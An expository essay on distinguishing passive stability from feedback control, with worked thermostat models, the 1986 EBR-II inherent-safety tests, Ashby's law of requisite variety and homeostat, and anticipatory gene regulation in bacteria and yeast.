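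The control theorist Jan Willems used the door closer, usually a spring and a cylinder of oil, to argue that control does not have to mean sensing something and then acting on it. The closer is a separate part, designed to govern the door's movement. An installer can tune it with a screwdriver, and without it the door stays open. Yet it contains no sensor and sends no signal. It shares a position and a force with the door, and the two move together. Willems regarded control as connecting one system to another so that the combination behaves as wanted, with sensor-and-motor feedback as a special case.

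His argument is good, and it means that finding a removable part is not enough to show feedback control. The part also has to respond to a measurement. A door closer does not, so a door fitted with one is passively stable, however much engineering went into it.

### Four ways to interfere

If the grades differ in what would happen under interference, the analyst has to interfere to tell them apart. Four kinds of interference are enough in most cases. For the two masses, assume the motor can push with at most 2 newtons and there is no other friction.

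| What the analyst does | Mass on a damped spring | Mass with sensor and motor |
|---|---|---|
| Freezes the position signal while the mass is at the target, then knocks it | There is no signal to freeze | The motor stays idle and the mass drifts away |
| Removes the power, then knocks it | It returns as before | It drifts away |
| Moves the target by 5 cm | It takes 0.03 joules to shift the anchor | Changing a number is enough |
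| Pushes steadily with 3 newtons | It settles 12 cm off | The motor saturates and the mass runs away |

Babcock and McShea report a natural version of the frozen signal. A dung beetle rolling its ball away from the pile holds a straight course over stones and through grass, steering by polarised light in the sky. When researchers fitted beetles with shields that blocked the view overhead, the beetles could not find their way from the pile. Their legs still worked, so they probably failed because they had lost the signal. Fitting other beetles with transparent shields would test whether the shield itself confuses them.

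Freezing a signal can give misleading results in several ways. The result depends on the value at which the signal is frozen. If the heated house has a heater with adjustable output, freezing the signal at h = 1 reproduces the jammed heater, so the house still recovers from an open door and the thermostat seems not to have mattered. If the same signal is frozen at full power, the house warms toward 35 °C. A backup sensor can hide the loss of the main one. Many systems are also passively stable, so they still recover without control, only more slowly.

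The test is hardest to apply when feedback runs through a whole chemical network. Bich and colleagues discuss the chemoton, Tibor Gánti's model of a minimal cell, in which three cycles of reactions, for metabolism, copying and membrane growth, feed one another. When the supply of nutrients changes, the rates of all three shift until they match again. The network has no separate feedback connection to cut. Blocking a link between the cycles makes the model cell fail, but it fails because it has lost a part it needs, which doesn't show whether the link carried a measurement.

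Cutting the power doesn't reliably distinguish passive stability from feedback control. The house with the jammed heater goes cold even though it was only passively stable, and the float valve keeps working even though it is a feedback controller. Reserves can also delay the result, as the heat stored in the house does.

Moving the target can be a misleading test when a passive system has a dial. Turning the jammed heater up from 1 to 1.2 makes the house settle at 22 °C, much as turning up a thermostat would. A later spell of colder weather can distinguish the two, because only a working thermostat can correct for it.

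Looking for saturation is the weakest of the four ways to tell the grades apart. Springs also have limits, since they can stretch out of shape or snap, and the spring in a tape measure pulls with nearly the same force at any length, as a saturated motor does. A powerful motor may never reach its limit in the range tested. Saturation is more useful for finding out what a controller can withstand.

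When the results conflict, the frozen-signal test should count most, because it tests most directly whether a measurement drives the correction. The other tests mainly help explain an odd result.

### A reactor without its control rods

On 3 April 1986, engineers did something close to this with the Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II), a sodium-cooled reactor in Idaho operated by Argonne National Laboratory and designed to produce 62.5 megawatts of heat. Normally, when a reactor's protection system detects trouble, it triggers a scram, rapidly inserting control rods to stop the chain reaction. *Results and Implications of the EBR-II Inherent Safety Demonstration Tests* (Planchon, Golden and colleagues, 1987) describes how the reactor lost its normal cooling at full power twice that day and shut itself down both times without a scram.

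In the loss-of-flow test, the operators bypassed the scrams that low flow would have set off and cut the power to the main coolant pumps, which took about 95 seconds to stop. With less sodium flowing past the fuel, the core grew hotter and its materials expanded. The expansion let more neutrons escape, which weakened the chain reaction. Temperatures in the core peaked after about 90 seconds and then fell as the reactor's power dropped.

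In the other test, the operators stopped the secondary loop, which carries heat away to the steam generators. The sodium entering the core warmed up, and by the time it was about 42 °C hotter, the reactor had shut down. Engineers measure reactivity, which is how far a chain reaction is from just sustaining itself, in units called dollars. Going from zero to full power lowered EBR-II's reactivity by about 0.30 dollars, and each extra degree at the inlet lowered it by about 0.0072 dollars. Dividing the first figure by the second shows that about 42 degrees of warming was enough to offset the 0.30 dollars regained as the power fell to zero.

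Engineers call these effects "reactivity feedbacks", but no part of the core measures a temperature and then responds to it. The hot metal itself expands, and nobody could change its expansion while holding its temperature fixed. By Nagel's criterion, the core counts as passively stable, like the pendulum. The effects did not depend on electricity either. Sackett (1997) notes in *Operating and Test Experience with EBR-II, the IFR Prototype* that the plant needed no emergency electrical power to protect its core.

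The reactor did have controllers during the loss-of-flow test. A special scram was armed in case the core got too hot, and a computer was ready to drop a control rod if the pumps slowed too quickly, but neither had to act. The engineers had also upgraded the pump controllers so that each pump stayed connected to its motor-generator set, whose spinning parts kept it turning for longer. Planchon and colleagues say the tests would have been impossible with the old controllers. For the hottest fuel cladding, allowing for uncertainty, they predicted a peak temperature of 802 °C with the 95-second coastdown and 672 °C with a 300-second one. So the passive shutdown is a property of a system that includes those heavy spinning parts, which are a standing reserve.

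The core's passive stability has limits, just as the bowl has a rim. Planchon and colleagues calculated that a control rod moving out of the core by mistake could easily overpower the passive effects. Before the loss-of-flow tests, the operators therefore disconnected the motors that move the rods, but kept the ability to drop the rods in. Passive stability also differs between reactors. Oxide fuel conducts heat poorly and runs much hotter inside than EBR-II's metal fuel, so Planchon and colleagues expected a core of uranium oxide to respond much less favourably.

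EBR-II also shows why an adjustable target is weak evidence of feedback control. When the engineers raised or lowered the coolant flow by 30 per cent, the power tended to follow. *SAS4A/SASSYS-1 Validation with EBR-II Tests Performed During the SHRT Testing Program*, a later check of a computer model against the data, describes tests that raised and lowered the core's power just by changing the flow of sodium and water elsewhere in the plant.

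### A pyramid that rights itself

Some passive systems work only if they are built with great precision. In 1966 the mathematicians John Conway and Richard Guy posed the problem of showing that a tetrahedron, a solid with four triangular faces, can rest on at least two of its faces if its weight is evenly spread. An answer appeared in 1969. With uneven weight, one stable face is possible, and Almádi, Dawson and Domokos (2025), in *Building a Monostable Tetrahedron*, describe what they believe is the first working model. When placed on any other face, the model tumbles to the stable one, directly from two of the faces and via another face from the third.

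*An Explicit Mono-Monostatic Polyhedron* (Schettini Gherardini, 2026) constructs an evenly weighted solid with 56,946 flat faces, only one of which is stable, and only one unstable balance point. The solid comes to rest on its stable face without a sensor or motor. The paper notes that each roll lowers the centre of mass, so the rolling has to end, and it can end only on a stable face.

In the tetrahedron, the centre of mass must lie in a small region that Almádi and colleagues call a loading zone. The largest loading zone for their shape fills 1.4 of its 669 cubic centimetres. To get the centre of mass there, they made the frame from carbon-fibre tubes a millimetre thick and put a core of tungsten carbide, which is denser than lead, on one side. According to Quanta Magazine's *A New Pyramid-Like Shape Always Lands the Same Side Up* (2025), the finished object weighs 120 grams, measures 50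 cm along its longest edge, and had to be accurate to a tenth of a gram and a tenth of a millimetre. The first version did not work because a stray blob of glue was stuck to one corner. When a technician removed the glue, the tetrahedron began to right itself.

The tetrahedron recovers from any change of position on a flat table, but from hardly any change to its own body. A controller that measured the object's orientation could have corrected for a blob of glue. The tetrahedron's recovery also depends on the table. Almádi and colleagues hope the work will help designers of lunar landers, several of which have tipped over, but doubt that anyone can make an object that rights itself passively on every kind of ground.

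Its target face is surprisingly easy to change, at least on paper. If the centre of mass were in a different loading zone, of 0.57 cubic centimetres, the same shape would come to rest on another face. Two further zones would make it rest on the remaining faces, but they are so small that, with the same frame, one of them would need a weight with a density of at least 234 grams per cubic centimetre, far beyond that of any material on Earth.

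### Steering toward stability

People can use passive stability without being passively stable themselves. Physics Today's *Humans control complex objects by guiding them toward stability* (2018) describes an experiment by Salah Bazzi, Dagmar Sternad and colleagues, prompted by the question of how people carry coffee without spilling it. People take about a quarter of a second to react to what they see, which is too slow to correct each slosh.

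The volunteers moved a shallow bowl with a ball in it along a straight track, as fast as they could without losing the ball. The bowl and ball existed only on a screen. A robotic arm that each volunteer held produced the forces a real ball would have, so here too a motor simulated the passive physics. In some trials, a visible bump halfway along the track jerked the bowl forward or backward.

To find out which movements were stable, the researchers calculated whether the gap between pairs of nearly identical movements would shrink or grow. This approach, called contraction theory, suits a short movement from one place to another because such a movement has no resting point or repeating cycle from which a Lyapunov function could measure distance. The researchers found one main stable region, where the ball is on the back half of the bowl and rolling forward. With practice, the volunteers became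 faster and lost the ball less often by bringing it into that region just before the bowl reached the bump.

An earlier experiment from Sternad's group found something similar in people bouncing a ball on a racket. If the racket is slowing down on its way up when it hits the ball, errors correct themselves. A ball that bounces too high comes down late, hits a slower racket and bounces lower the next time. Beginners often hit the ball when the racket is moving fastest, which takes the least effort, but then they have to watch every bounce and adjust. With practice, players drift toward the stable timing and no longer have to correct every bounce.

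The volunteers could see the bump on the screen and prepare for the knock before it came, which the ball and bowl alone cannot do. They could not raise the rim, but they could choose where the ball would be and how it would be moving when the knock came. The result doesn't show whether they compared possible movements or had learned, over many trials, to make a certain movement when they saw a bump.

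## Finding what an error-correcting loop can withstand

Once an analyst knows that a measurement drives the correction, the next step is to find which disturbances the loop can correct. Feedback control needs no information about causes, so it can deal with ones its designer never thought of. *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose*, a chapter of *The Things We Do*, describes a car's cruise control, which measures only speed. It can't detect a hill, a headwind, a newly attached trailer or a fouled spark plug, but each of these slows the car, so the cruise control gives the engine more fuel.

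The drawback is that the correction starts only after the effect does. The one-equation model of a heated house shows how much this delay matters. The heater can warm the house by up to 2.5 °C per hour, and holding it at 20 °C takes h = 1 when it is 10 °C outdoors.

### On-off, proportional and integral control

A heater that switched at exactly 20 °C would turn on and off continually, so real thermostats leave a gap between the temperatures at which the heater starts and stops. Suppose it starts at 19.5 °C and stops at 20.5 °C. When it is 10 °C outdoors, the room takes an hour to cool across the gap and 40 minutes to warm back up. The temperature never settles, but it stays well inside the target set of 18 to 22 °C.

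Proportional control replaces the switch with a heater whose output is a multiple of the error:

h = kp × e, where e = 20 − T

This heater cannot hold the room at 20 °C, because at 20 °C the error is zero, the heater is off and the room cools. The room settles where the heating equals the heat loss, which leaves an error of

e = (20 − To)/(1 + 10kp)

With kp = 2, the room settles at 19.5 °C when it is 10 °C outdoors and at 19.0 °C when it is freezing. With kp = 0.5, it settles at 18.3 °C and 16.7 °C. A larger kp reduces the remaining error but never removes it, because the heater produces heat only when there is an error.

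The same thing happens in the Watt governor, a famous feedback device that controls a steam engine with two balls on hinged arms. The balls swing outward as the engine speeds up, which closes the steam valve. The engine's speed still depends weakly on the load. Weinberger (2025), in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, points out that this follows from textbooks' own equations, even though they often say that the governor keeps the speed constant. An engine driving an extra loom needs more steam, and the valve opens further only if the balls hang lower, which requires the engine to turn more slowly. Weinberger therefore prefers to describe the governor as matching the supply of steam to demand, which is a fair description of any proportional controller.

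Engineers first removed the remaining error by hand. They added a constant, called the reset, to the controller's output and adjusted it until the error disappeared, according to Bernhardsson and Åström in *Control System Design*. In the house, a constant of 1 gives exactly 20 °C when it is 10 °C outdoors. If the outdoor temperature then falls to 0 °C, the room settles at 19.5 °C and someone has to adjust the constant again.

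Integral control makes this adjustment automatically by adding up past errors:

h = kp × e + ki × (the sum of e over time)

If the room settles under this rule, it must settle at 20 °C. At any other temperature, the sum would keep growing or shrinking, so the heater's output would keep changing. With kp = 2 and ki = 1, a sudden fall from 10 to 0 °C outdoors cools the room by at most 0.36 °C, reaching that low after about an hour. Four hours after the fall, the error is below 0.1 °C and still shrinking.

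The argument works only for a constant disturbance. If the outdoor temperature keeps falling by 1 °C per hour, the heater's output has to keep rising, so the sum has to keep growing. The room then stays 0.1 °C too cold for as long as the fall continues.

### Integral control in a bacterium

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* uses the same method to keep its senses working. When a nutrient binds to its receptors, the signal that makes the cell tumble becomes weaker, so the cell swims straight for longer. If the nutrient then stays at its new level, the signal returns to its resting strength. *A biomolecular proportional integral controller based on feedback regulations of protein level* credits Yi and colleagues (2000) with showing that this adaptation results from integral feedback.

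Two enzymes do the adding up. CheR attaches small chemical tags called methyl groups to the receptors, and CheB removes them. More tags mean a stronger tumble signal. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose CheR adds 50 tags a minute whatever the signal, while CheB removes tags at a rate equal to half the signal. The signal then settles at 100, where the two rates are equal.

If a nutrient cuts the signal to 40, CheB removes only 20 tags a minute. The number of tags rises by 30 a minute at first, and the signal recovers with it, reaching about 78 after two minutes and 95 after five. The signal can settle only at 100, however much nutrient there is, because the number of tags is a running total of the past error.

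Doubling CheR in this example raises the resting signal to 200, and the cell still returns to it exactly after a disturbance. In 1999 Uri Alon and colleagues changed the amounts of the chemotaxis proteins in living cells. The resting rate of tumbling and the time needed to adapt both changed, but the cells still returned almost exactly to the rate they had before the stimulus. *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli* explains that more CheR shortens the adaptation time.

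*Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation* suggests that perfect adaptation may be extremely rare and that near-perfect adaptation may be good enough for a cell. In the example, perfect adaptation depends on CheR working at the same rate however many tags the receptors already carry. If CheR slowed as the receptors filled up, a small error would remain.

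A changing input also leaves an error, as it did in the house. Dufour, Fu and colleagues (2014) point out in *Limits of Feedback Control in Bacterial Chemotaxis* that the signal returns to rest only when the input is constant, but a swimming cell changes its input by moving. If the nutrient lowers the signal by a further 10 units every minute, the signal in the example stays at 80. This error helps the bacterium by making it tumble less while conditions improve.

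Adaptation also prevents saturation. *Autonomous and Assisted Control for Synthetic Microbiology* describes how the receptors become less sensitive as nutrient concentration rises, so the cell can respond to changes over a wide range.

### Delay

A radiator takes time to warm up, and a thermometer in the hall takes time to register it. To see what delay does, let x be the distance of the room from its target, and suppose the loop corrects at a rate k based on a reading that is d hours old:

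x′(t) = −k x(t − d)

With no delay, x shrinks smoothly to zero. To find the delay at which x stops shrinking, suppose it swings at a constant size, as x = cos(ωt), where ω is 2π divided by the time for one full swing. Substituting this into the equation shows that the delay must be a quarter of a full swing, so ωd = π/2, and that the correction rate k must equal ω. Therefore kd = π/2, or about 1.57. The loop is stable only if kd is below this value.

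A loop that corrects at 2 per hour therefore tolerates a delay of up to π/4 hours, or about 47 minutes. If the delay is under about 11 minutes, the room approaches its target without overshooting. Between 11 and 47 minutes, it overshoots but settles. Beyond 47 minutes, each correction is still strong when the room is already moving the right way, so the swings grow.

The limit is slightly higher for the real house, about 49 minutes, because its walls leak heat without any delay. The swings also can't grow forever, because the heater can at most alternate between off and full power.

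Too much delay shows up in a temperature record as regular swings, each lasting about four times the delay, or a little over three hours here. The usual remedy is to correct more gently. Halving k doubles the delay the loop can tolerate, but under proportional control it also raises the remaining error from 0.48 to 0.91 °C when it is 10 °C outdoors. A designer who can't shorten the delay has to accept either a larger steady error or a greater risk of swings.

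### Saturation

Suppose the outdoor temperature drops suddenly from 10 to −15 °C and stays there for four hours. Holding the room at 20 °C would take h = 35/10 = 3.5, but the heater can give only 2.5. Even if it runs at full power from the first instant, the room cools as

T = 10 + 10e^(−t/10)

The room falls below 18 °C after 2.2 hours and reaches 16.7 °C when the front passes. No way of using the thermometer could keep it warmer, because the heater runs at full power throughout. To stay above 18 °C, the room would have to start at 21.9 °C.

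Real feedback rules do no better, and most do worse because they take time to reach full power. The table shows the results for the same house and front.

| Control rule | Temperature at the start | Time until the room falls below 18 °C | Lowest temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full power whenever the room is below 20 °C | 20.0 °C | 2.2 hours | 16.7 °C |
| Proportional, kp = 2 | 19.5 °C | 1.4 hours | 16.2 °C |
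| Proportional and integral, kp = 2, ki = 1 | 20.0 °C | 1.9 hours | 16.5 °C |

On-off control does best in this emergency, although it is the crudest method.

Integral control causes another problem after the front has passed. While the heater is at its limit, the room stays too cold and the sum of past errors keeps growing, though it can no longer affect the heater. Johansson, in *Control Theory and Practice*, describes this as the controller's state "winding up" while the feedback loop is open, meaning that the measurement no longer influences the output. When the weather returns to 10 °C, the accumulated sum keeps the heater at full power for more than two hours after the room has passed 20 °C. The room overshoots to about 23.2 °C, so the same front pushes it out of its target set twice, first too cold and then too warm. Designers prevent this by stopping or correcting the sum while the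 heater is at its limit.

During saturation, the recorded output stays at its maximum while the error grows. An analyst who has only the temperature record can look for a sudden loss of control as the load increases. This heater can keep the indoor temperature at 20 °C until the outdoor temperature falls below −5 °C, so tests in milder weather would not reveal the limit.

### The law of requisite variety

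A heater that is too weak lacks a response needed in very cold weather. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby generalizes this limit by treating regulation as a game. A disturbance D determines the row of a table, and the regulator R sees the row and then chooses a column. The entry where they meet is the outcome.

| Disturbance | Response α | Response β | Response γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
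| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

If the target is outcome a, the regulator can always get it by responding to disturbance 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. It could also get b every time, or c every time. But if the regulator had only α and β, it could not get a when disturbance 3 occurred.

No outcome appears twice in the same column of this table, so the regulator needs a different response for each disturbance to keep the outcome the same. With c responses, it can do this for at most c disturbances before it has to accept a different outcome. Ashby proves that in any table like this, r disturbances and c responses lead to at least r/c different outcomes. With nine disturbances and three responses, there are at least three.

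Under Ashby's law of requisite variety, the variety of the outcomes, measured in logarithms, is at least the variety of the disturbances minus the variety of the responses. He sums this up as "variety can destroy variety", and notes that the law does not depend on the properties of any material or machine because it is a fact about how entries can be arranged in a table. One of his exercises applies it to a ship whose bridge can order one of nine engine speeds every five seconds and one of fifty rudder positions every second, or about 6.3 bits per second in total. If this control is normally enough, the disturbances from gusts, traffic and shoals that need a response should not normally exceed that rate.

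The law's condition is necessary but not sufficient, because the responses have to be the right ones as well as numerous enough. In another of Ashby's tables, with five disturbances and four responses, the regulator can always get outcome a, cannot always get b and can never get c. Similarly, a heater with a thousand settings between zero and 2.5 would still fail at −15 °C.

Passive stability also fits into this scheme. If a column has repeated outcomes, one unchanging response handles several disturbances. Ashby allows for this by subtracting the variety that the surroundings absorb without the regulator's help, and he remarks that this absorption is occasionally enough for survival. An example is a deep bowl that returns a ball to the bottom after any ordinary knock.

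### Why the loop needs some of the error it prevents

In the game, the regulator sees the disturbance before it responds, but a thermostat senses only the outcome. Ashby argues that a regulator that senses only the outcome cannot be perfect. If two different disturbances led to the same outcome, it would give the same response to both, and that outcome would appear twice in one column, which the table does not allow. Different disturbances must therefore lead to different outcomes.

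He also explains this in terms of information. Information about the disturbance reaches the regulator only through its effect on the controlled variable, so the better the regulator holds that variable constant, the less information it receives. If it held the variable perfectly constant, it would receive none and could not choose the right response.

Proportional control in the house reduces the effect of the weather on room temperature but doesn't remove it. The room settles at 19.5 °C when it is 10 °C outdoors and at 19.0 °C when it is 0 °C, so a ten-degree difference outdoors becomes about half a degree indoors. Someone sitting in the room would consider this very good regulation, even though a strict count of outcomes would show none, because two outdoor temperatures still produce two room temperatures. Ashby also allows for imperfect regulation when a variable ranges from comfortable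 to fatal, because small errors then provide the information that prevents large ones.

Integral control can end with no error, but only by responding to errors along the way. The proof does not directly cover this case because it assumes that the response depends only on the present outcome, whereas an integral controller also uses a stored total of past errors. When the outdoor temperature falls from 10 to 0 °C, the heater's output must rise from 1 to 2. With ki = 1, the error added up over time must equal exactly one degree-hour, for example half a degree for two hours. A larger ki reduces this amount but cannot reduce it to zero, and the loop's delay limits how large ki can be.

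A feedback loop responds to an error only after it appears, so an analyst can tell feedback from other kinds of protection by looking for that error. If the outdoor temperature falls suddenly and without compensation, and the room shows no dip at all, either its heating was already rising for another reason or the thermometer is too coarse to register the dip.

### Whether derivative action is anticipation

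The best reply to the claim that feedback never anticipates is derivative action, the response to how fast the error is changing. In the house, a controller with proportional and derivative action uses

h = 1 + kp × (e + Td × e′)

where e′ is the rate of change of the error and 1 is the constant reset for 10 °C outdoors. The quantity in brackets is a straight-line estimate of what the error will be after a time Td. The controller responds to a prediction, and Td looks very much like a horizon.

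Derivative action does gain time. When the same front arrives, the room is still at 20 °C, so the error is zero. With kp = 2 and no derivative term, the controller initially leaves h at 1 and takes about 28 minutes to reach full power. With a derivative term and Td = 45 minutes, it reaches full power at once, because the room has started to cool and extrapolating that cooling in a straight line over 45 minutes gives an error of 0.75 °C.

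This is the best case in the table above, and the room still falls below 18 °C after 2.2 hours, compared with 1.9 hours without the derivative term. The derivative term's prediction brings the loop close to the limit of what any response could do after the front has arrived.

Until the room begins to cool, the error and its rate of change are both zero, so the estimate stays at zero whether Td is 45 minutes or three days. *PID Control* (2020), a chapter of Åström and Murray's textbook, warns that straight-line prediction amplifies measurement noise and that the designer must choose its horizon with care. A longer Td amplifies the noise more. If noise changes the thermometer reading by 0.1 °C within a minute, the measured rate is 6 °C per hour. With a Td of 45 minutes, the estimated error is about 4.5 °C, and the heater jumps to full power or switches off although the room's temperature has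 not changed.

The reply is partly right about disturbances that build up slowly. If the front takes six hours to arrive, the first slight cooling of the room is evidence that more is coming, and a controller with derivative action responds before most of the cold has come. The controller is still not acting in advance, but the practical difference may be small when a disturbance starts gently and grows steadily. The difference is greatest when a disturbance is sudden, because there is no early evidence to respond to.

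### Ashby's homeostat

All of these loops have a fixed design. If someone wires the thermostat backwards, so that it turns the heat on when the room is too warm, a room slightly above 20 °C will climb toward 35 °C. In *Design for a Brain* (1952), Ashby describes the homeostat, a machine he built to recover from faults of this kind.

The homeostat has four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. Each unit sends the other three a current proportional to how far its own magnet has swung from the centre, and these currents push their magnets. Each unit's settings determine how strongly an incoming current pushes and in which direction. With some settings, the magnets return to the centre whenever someone displaces them, while with others they move away from it at increasing speed.

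Each unit also has a stepping switch with 25 positions, whose settings came from a published table of random numbers. The four switches together allow 390,625 (25⁴) combinations. When a magnet swings about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closes and that unit's switch moves to a new position every two or three seconds until the magnet returns. The switch then stays where it is. Ashby calls such a system ultrastable.

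To test the machine, he reversed the connection through which a single unit acted on itself. The unit's magnet moved out of control until the switch moved, and the first new setting happened to work. He reversed the connection again, and this time three settings failed before the fourth brought the magnet back. He then tried a complication he had not thought of when he built the machine, joining two magnets with a glass fibre so that they had to move together. The machine became unstable, then reached new settings that worked. When he removed the fibre, it became unstable again, which shows that the new settings had depended on the fibre.

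Ashby compares the homeostat with an aeroplane's automatic pilot. If someone reverses the connections to the ailerons, the wing flaps that control roll, an ordinary autopilot keeps making any roll worse. An ultrastable one would also make the roll worse at first, but would then change its settings until one levelled the plane.

### Whether trial and error is a grade of its own

An ultrastable system can withstand a change in the effect of its own actions, which ordinary feedback cannot. That could justify a separate grade. However, Di Paolo (2006) notes that one can describe the same system either as a single complex regulator that is stable against two kinds of disturbance, or as a simple regulator that reorganises itself when the less frequent kind occurs. The choice depends on which quantities the analyst treats as variables and which as fixed settings.

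In terms of foresight, the homeostat belongs with feedback control. It has a quick loop that corrects small deviations and a slower one that changes the settings after a large deviation, and both act only after an error. It does not plan, because it takes each new setting from a random list without comparing settings first.

The homeostat also gains nothing from experience. Ashby admits that if it adapts to one environment, then to another, and then returns to the original, it searches again as if for the first time. Animals do better, and he quotes a classic account of *Stentor*, a single-celled pond animal, in a stream of irritating particles. It bends away, then reverses the current it makes with its hairs, then contracts into its tube. If the particles are still there when it comes out, it skips the earlier steps and contracts at once. The animal now responds faster, but still only after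 the particles have reached it.

Trial and error also works only if the system survives its errors. Ashby points out that the relay must close before the variable reaches its fatal limit, or the search never starts. He describes a seven-year-old girl who could not feel pain and had leaned against a hot stove until her mother smelt burning flesh. She lacked the signal that should have made her move before the damage was serious.

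A well-placed limit can still fail if the danger is sudden. Ashby imagines a homeostat in an environment where one position of the magnets releases a powerful spring. The machine would not try to avoid that position, because nothing happens on the way to it. He observes that hunters, trappers and poisoners rely on the same weakness in animals. A stalking cat keeps the scene peaceful until the last moment, and someone poisoning vermin must make sure the first dose kills.

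The search can also take too long. If one setting in ten works and each trial lasts three seconds, the average search takes 30 seconds, which a plane close to the ground may not have. The time grows very quickly when one setting has to suit several environments. In Ashby's example, a system that needs a second on average to find a setting for one environment would need about a minute and a half for three and 3.2 billion centuries for twenty. He concludes that brains must work differently, and suggests that they adapt in many partly independent parts, so that each can succeed without disturbing the others.

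This makes the search faster but doesn't help against a danger that kills at the first encounter. An individual cannot learn from a failure that kills it, but a population can adapt if some of its members happen to have a protective response and survive to pass it on.

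## Finding action in advance that involves no planning

The house in the last example fell below 18 °C because nothing turned the heater up until the cold had reached the thermometer. A barometer can turn it up earlier, because air pressure usually falls ahead of a cold front. Suppose the owner connects one to the heater with a single rule. When the pressure drops by a set amount, the heater runs at full power until the room reaches 22 °C, then holds it there for twelve hours.

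The front brings −15 °C for four hours. To stay in the target set throughout, the room has to be at about 21.9 °C when the front arrives. At full power, with 10 °C outdoors, the room warms from 20 to 21.9 °C in just under 1.4 hours. If the barometer gives that much warning, or a few hours more, the room is still at 18 °C when the front leaves. With only one hour's warning, the room is at 21.4 °C when the front arrives and drops below 18 °C about 26 minutes before it leaves.

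The barometer rule is a cue-triggered response. It does not predict the room's temperature or compare heating schedules. The owner compared schedules once, to pick 22 °C, and the rule contains only the result.

An owner with no barometer could keep the thermostat at 22 °C all winter, and the house would get through the front equally well. Holding 22 °C when it is 10 °C outdoors takes h = 1.2 instead of 1, so this standing reserve uses 20 per cent more heat. Over a day, the extra heat equals 4.8 hours of normal running. A false alarm from the barometer, which keeps the house at 22 °C for twelve hours when no front arrives, wastes about 2.7 hours' worth. Even with a false alarm every day, the barometer rule would use little more than half as much extra heat as the reserve.

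The reserve is better when the barometer gives no warning. Cold often comes on clear, still nights under high pressure. If the same four hours of cold came on such a night, the barometer rule would do no better than the thermostat alone.

### Warmth as a sign that oxygen will run out

Evolution can produce this kind of rule without a designer. *Escherichia coli* moves between the outside world and the guts of mammals. When a host swallows it, its surroundings warm to 37 °C at once and run out of oxygen some time later, so warmth is an early sign of low oxygen.

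In *Predictive Behavior Within Microbial Genetic Networks*, Tagkopoulos, Liu and Tavazoie (2008) grew the bacteria in vessels where temperature and oxygen could vary separately, and measured gene activity across the whole genome. Warming the cells from 25 to 37 °C turned down the genes for respiration with oxygen, even though the vessel had plenty of oxygen. Across all genes, the response to losing oxygen correlated with the response to warming (r = 0.39), but only weakly with the response to osmotic stress (0.11) and almost not at all with the response to ultraviolet light (−0.06).

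The team then reversed the natural pairing for 42 cycles, raising oxygen 40 minutes after the temperature rose and lowering it 40 minutes after the temperature fell. They varied the length of each phase at random so that the cells could not adapt to a fixed rhythm. In fewer than a hundred generations, growth in the warm, oxygen-rich phase increased by more than 50 per cent. The correlation between the two responses, measured 16 minutes after warming, fell from 0.53 in the ancestors to 0.19 in their descendants.

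This shows that the cell's chemistry does not force warmth and oxygen loss to have the same effect, but not that the link helps a cell in a real gut. *E. coli* had the link in the other direction too, since losing oxygen turned on genes that protect against heat. A cell that has just lost its oxygen in a gut is already warm, so this response cannot prepare it for warming. Tagkopoulos and colleagues suggest that the response helps the cell confirm where it is, but they allow that some unknown feature of the wild environment could explain the correlations. *Natural Variation in Preparation for Nutrient Depletion Reveals a Cost–Benefit Tradeoff* concludes from the laboratory evolution only that the extra response was neutral or costly when the cells did not need it.

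Tagkopoulos and colleagues also ran a simulation that shows how few parts a delayed response needs. Simulated cells with randomly mutating networks of genes and proteins competed for food. In one environment, food appeared shortly after either of two signals, but not after both together. The fittest network had 31 links, of which only 11 were essential. When one signal arrives, the network makes a protein that starts production of the food-gathering enzyme and also keeps that enzyme inactive. When the signal ends, this protein breaks down quickly enough that the enzyme becomes active as the food appears.

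### Links that run in one direction

A one-way link from an early event to a later one is better evidence of action in advance. In *Adaptive prediction of environmental changes by microorganisms*, Mitchell, Romano and colleagues (2009) reported such links in *E. coli* and baker's yeast. Mitchell's doctoral thesis, *Adaptive Environmental Conditioning* (2009), describes the experiments in more detail.

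As *E. coli* travels down the gut, it meets the sugar lactose before another sugar, maltose. In the laboratory, lactose raised the activity of the maltose genes to about a third of the level that maltose produced. Maltose had no effect on the lactose genes.

Mitchell tested whether the early activity was useful by growing cells with lactose for three hours, moving them to maltose and comparing their numbers two and a half hours later with those of cells that had not had lactose. The pretreated cells had grown only a few per cent more. Reversing the sugars gave no advantage, and neither did replacing lactose with galactose or sucrose. Three lines of bacteria grown for 500 generations on lactose without maltose had lost much of the early response, although they still grew normally on maltose.

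Yeast in fermenting wine meets heat and alcohol before oxidative stress, the chemical damage that comes with a switch to respiration. Cells that had a mild dose of heat and then of alcohol survived severe oxidative stress 58 times better than unprepared cells. A mild osmotic shock gave almost no protection. Mitchell also tested 29 strains, each lacking one gene from the group that heat turns on early. About two thirds were more sensitive to oxidative stress, but none was significantly more sensitive to heat. This is good evidence that heat turns on genes that are useful only later.

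Preparing early is not always worthwhile. In Mitchell's mathematical model, it becomes less worthwhile as the delay between the two events grows or as its benefit shrinks relative to the resources it uses. Between the conditions that favor full preparation and those that favor none, the best strategy is to prepare partially, as the cells did for maltose. The same trade-off applies to the house, which loses some of the extra heat before the front arrives.

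### Whether the microbial links are only correlations

Genes often respond to several signals for reasons unrelated to future conditions, so the measurements above leave room to doubt whether preparing the cell is the reason the links exist. *Biological Prescience*, a review of anticipation in organisms, notes that in the lactose work Mitchell and colleagues did not directly measure how much sooner the prepared cells produced the maltose enzyme.

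Evolving a new link would be a stronger test. Mitchell tried this over 113 daily cycles, exposing bacteria to maltose before either heat shock or lactose, but detected no link between maltose and what followed. The bacteria did become better at growing on glycerol, their food throughout, and more resistant to heat. The assays may have been too coarse to detect a weak link.

Mahilkar, Venkataraman and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental Evolution of Anticipatory Regulation in Escherichia coli*, had more success. They alternated rhamnose, a sugar, with paraquat, a herbicide that causes oxidative damage, for about 850 generations. By around 600 generations, all three lines of bacteria grew faster in paraquat after a period in rhamnose. Lines exposed to only one of the two did not gain this advantage. Rhamnose had begun to turn on *soxS*, a gene that helps defend the cell against oxidative damage.

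The result is encouraging but not conclusive. The experiment had only three lines, and the paper marks some differences as notable at p < 0.15, a much looser threshold than usual. The experiment also lacks a control to show whether the order of the two substances mattered, because a third set of bacteria, meant to receive both at once, stopped growing after four transfers.

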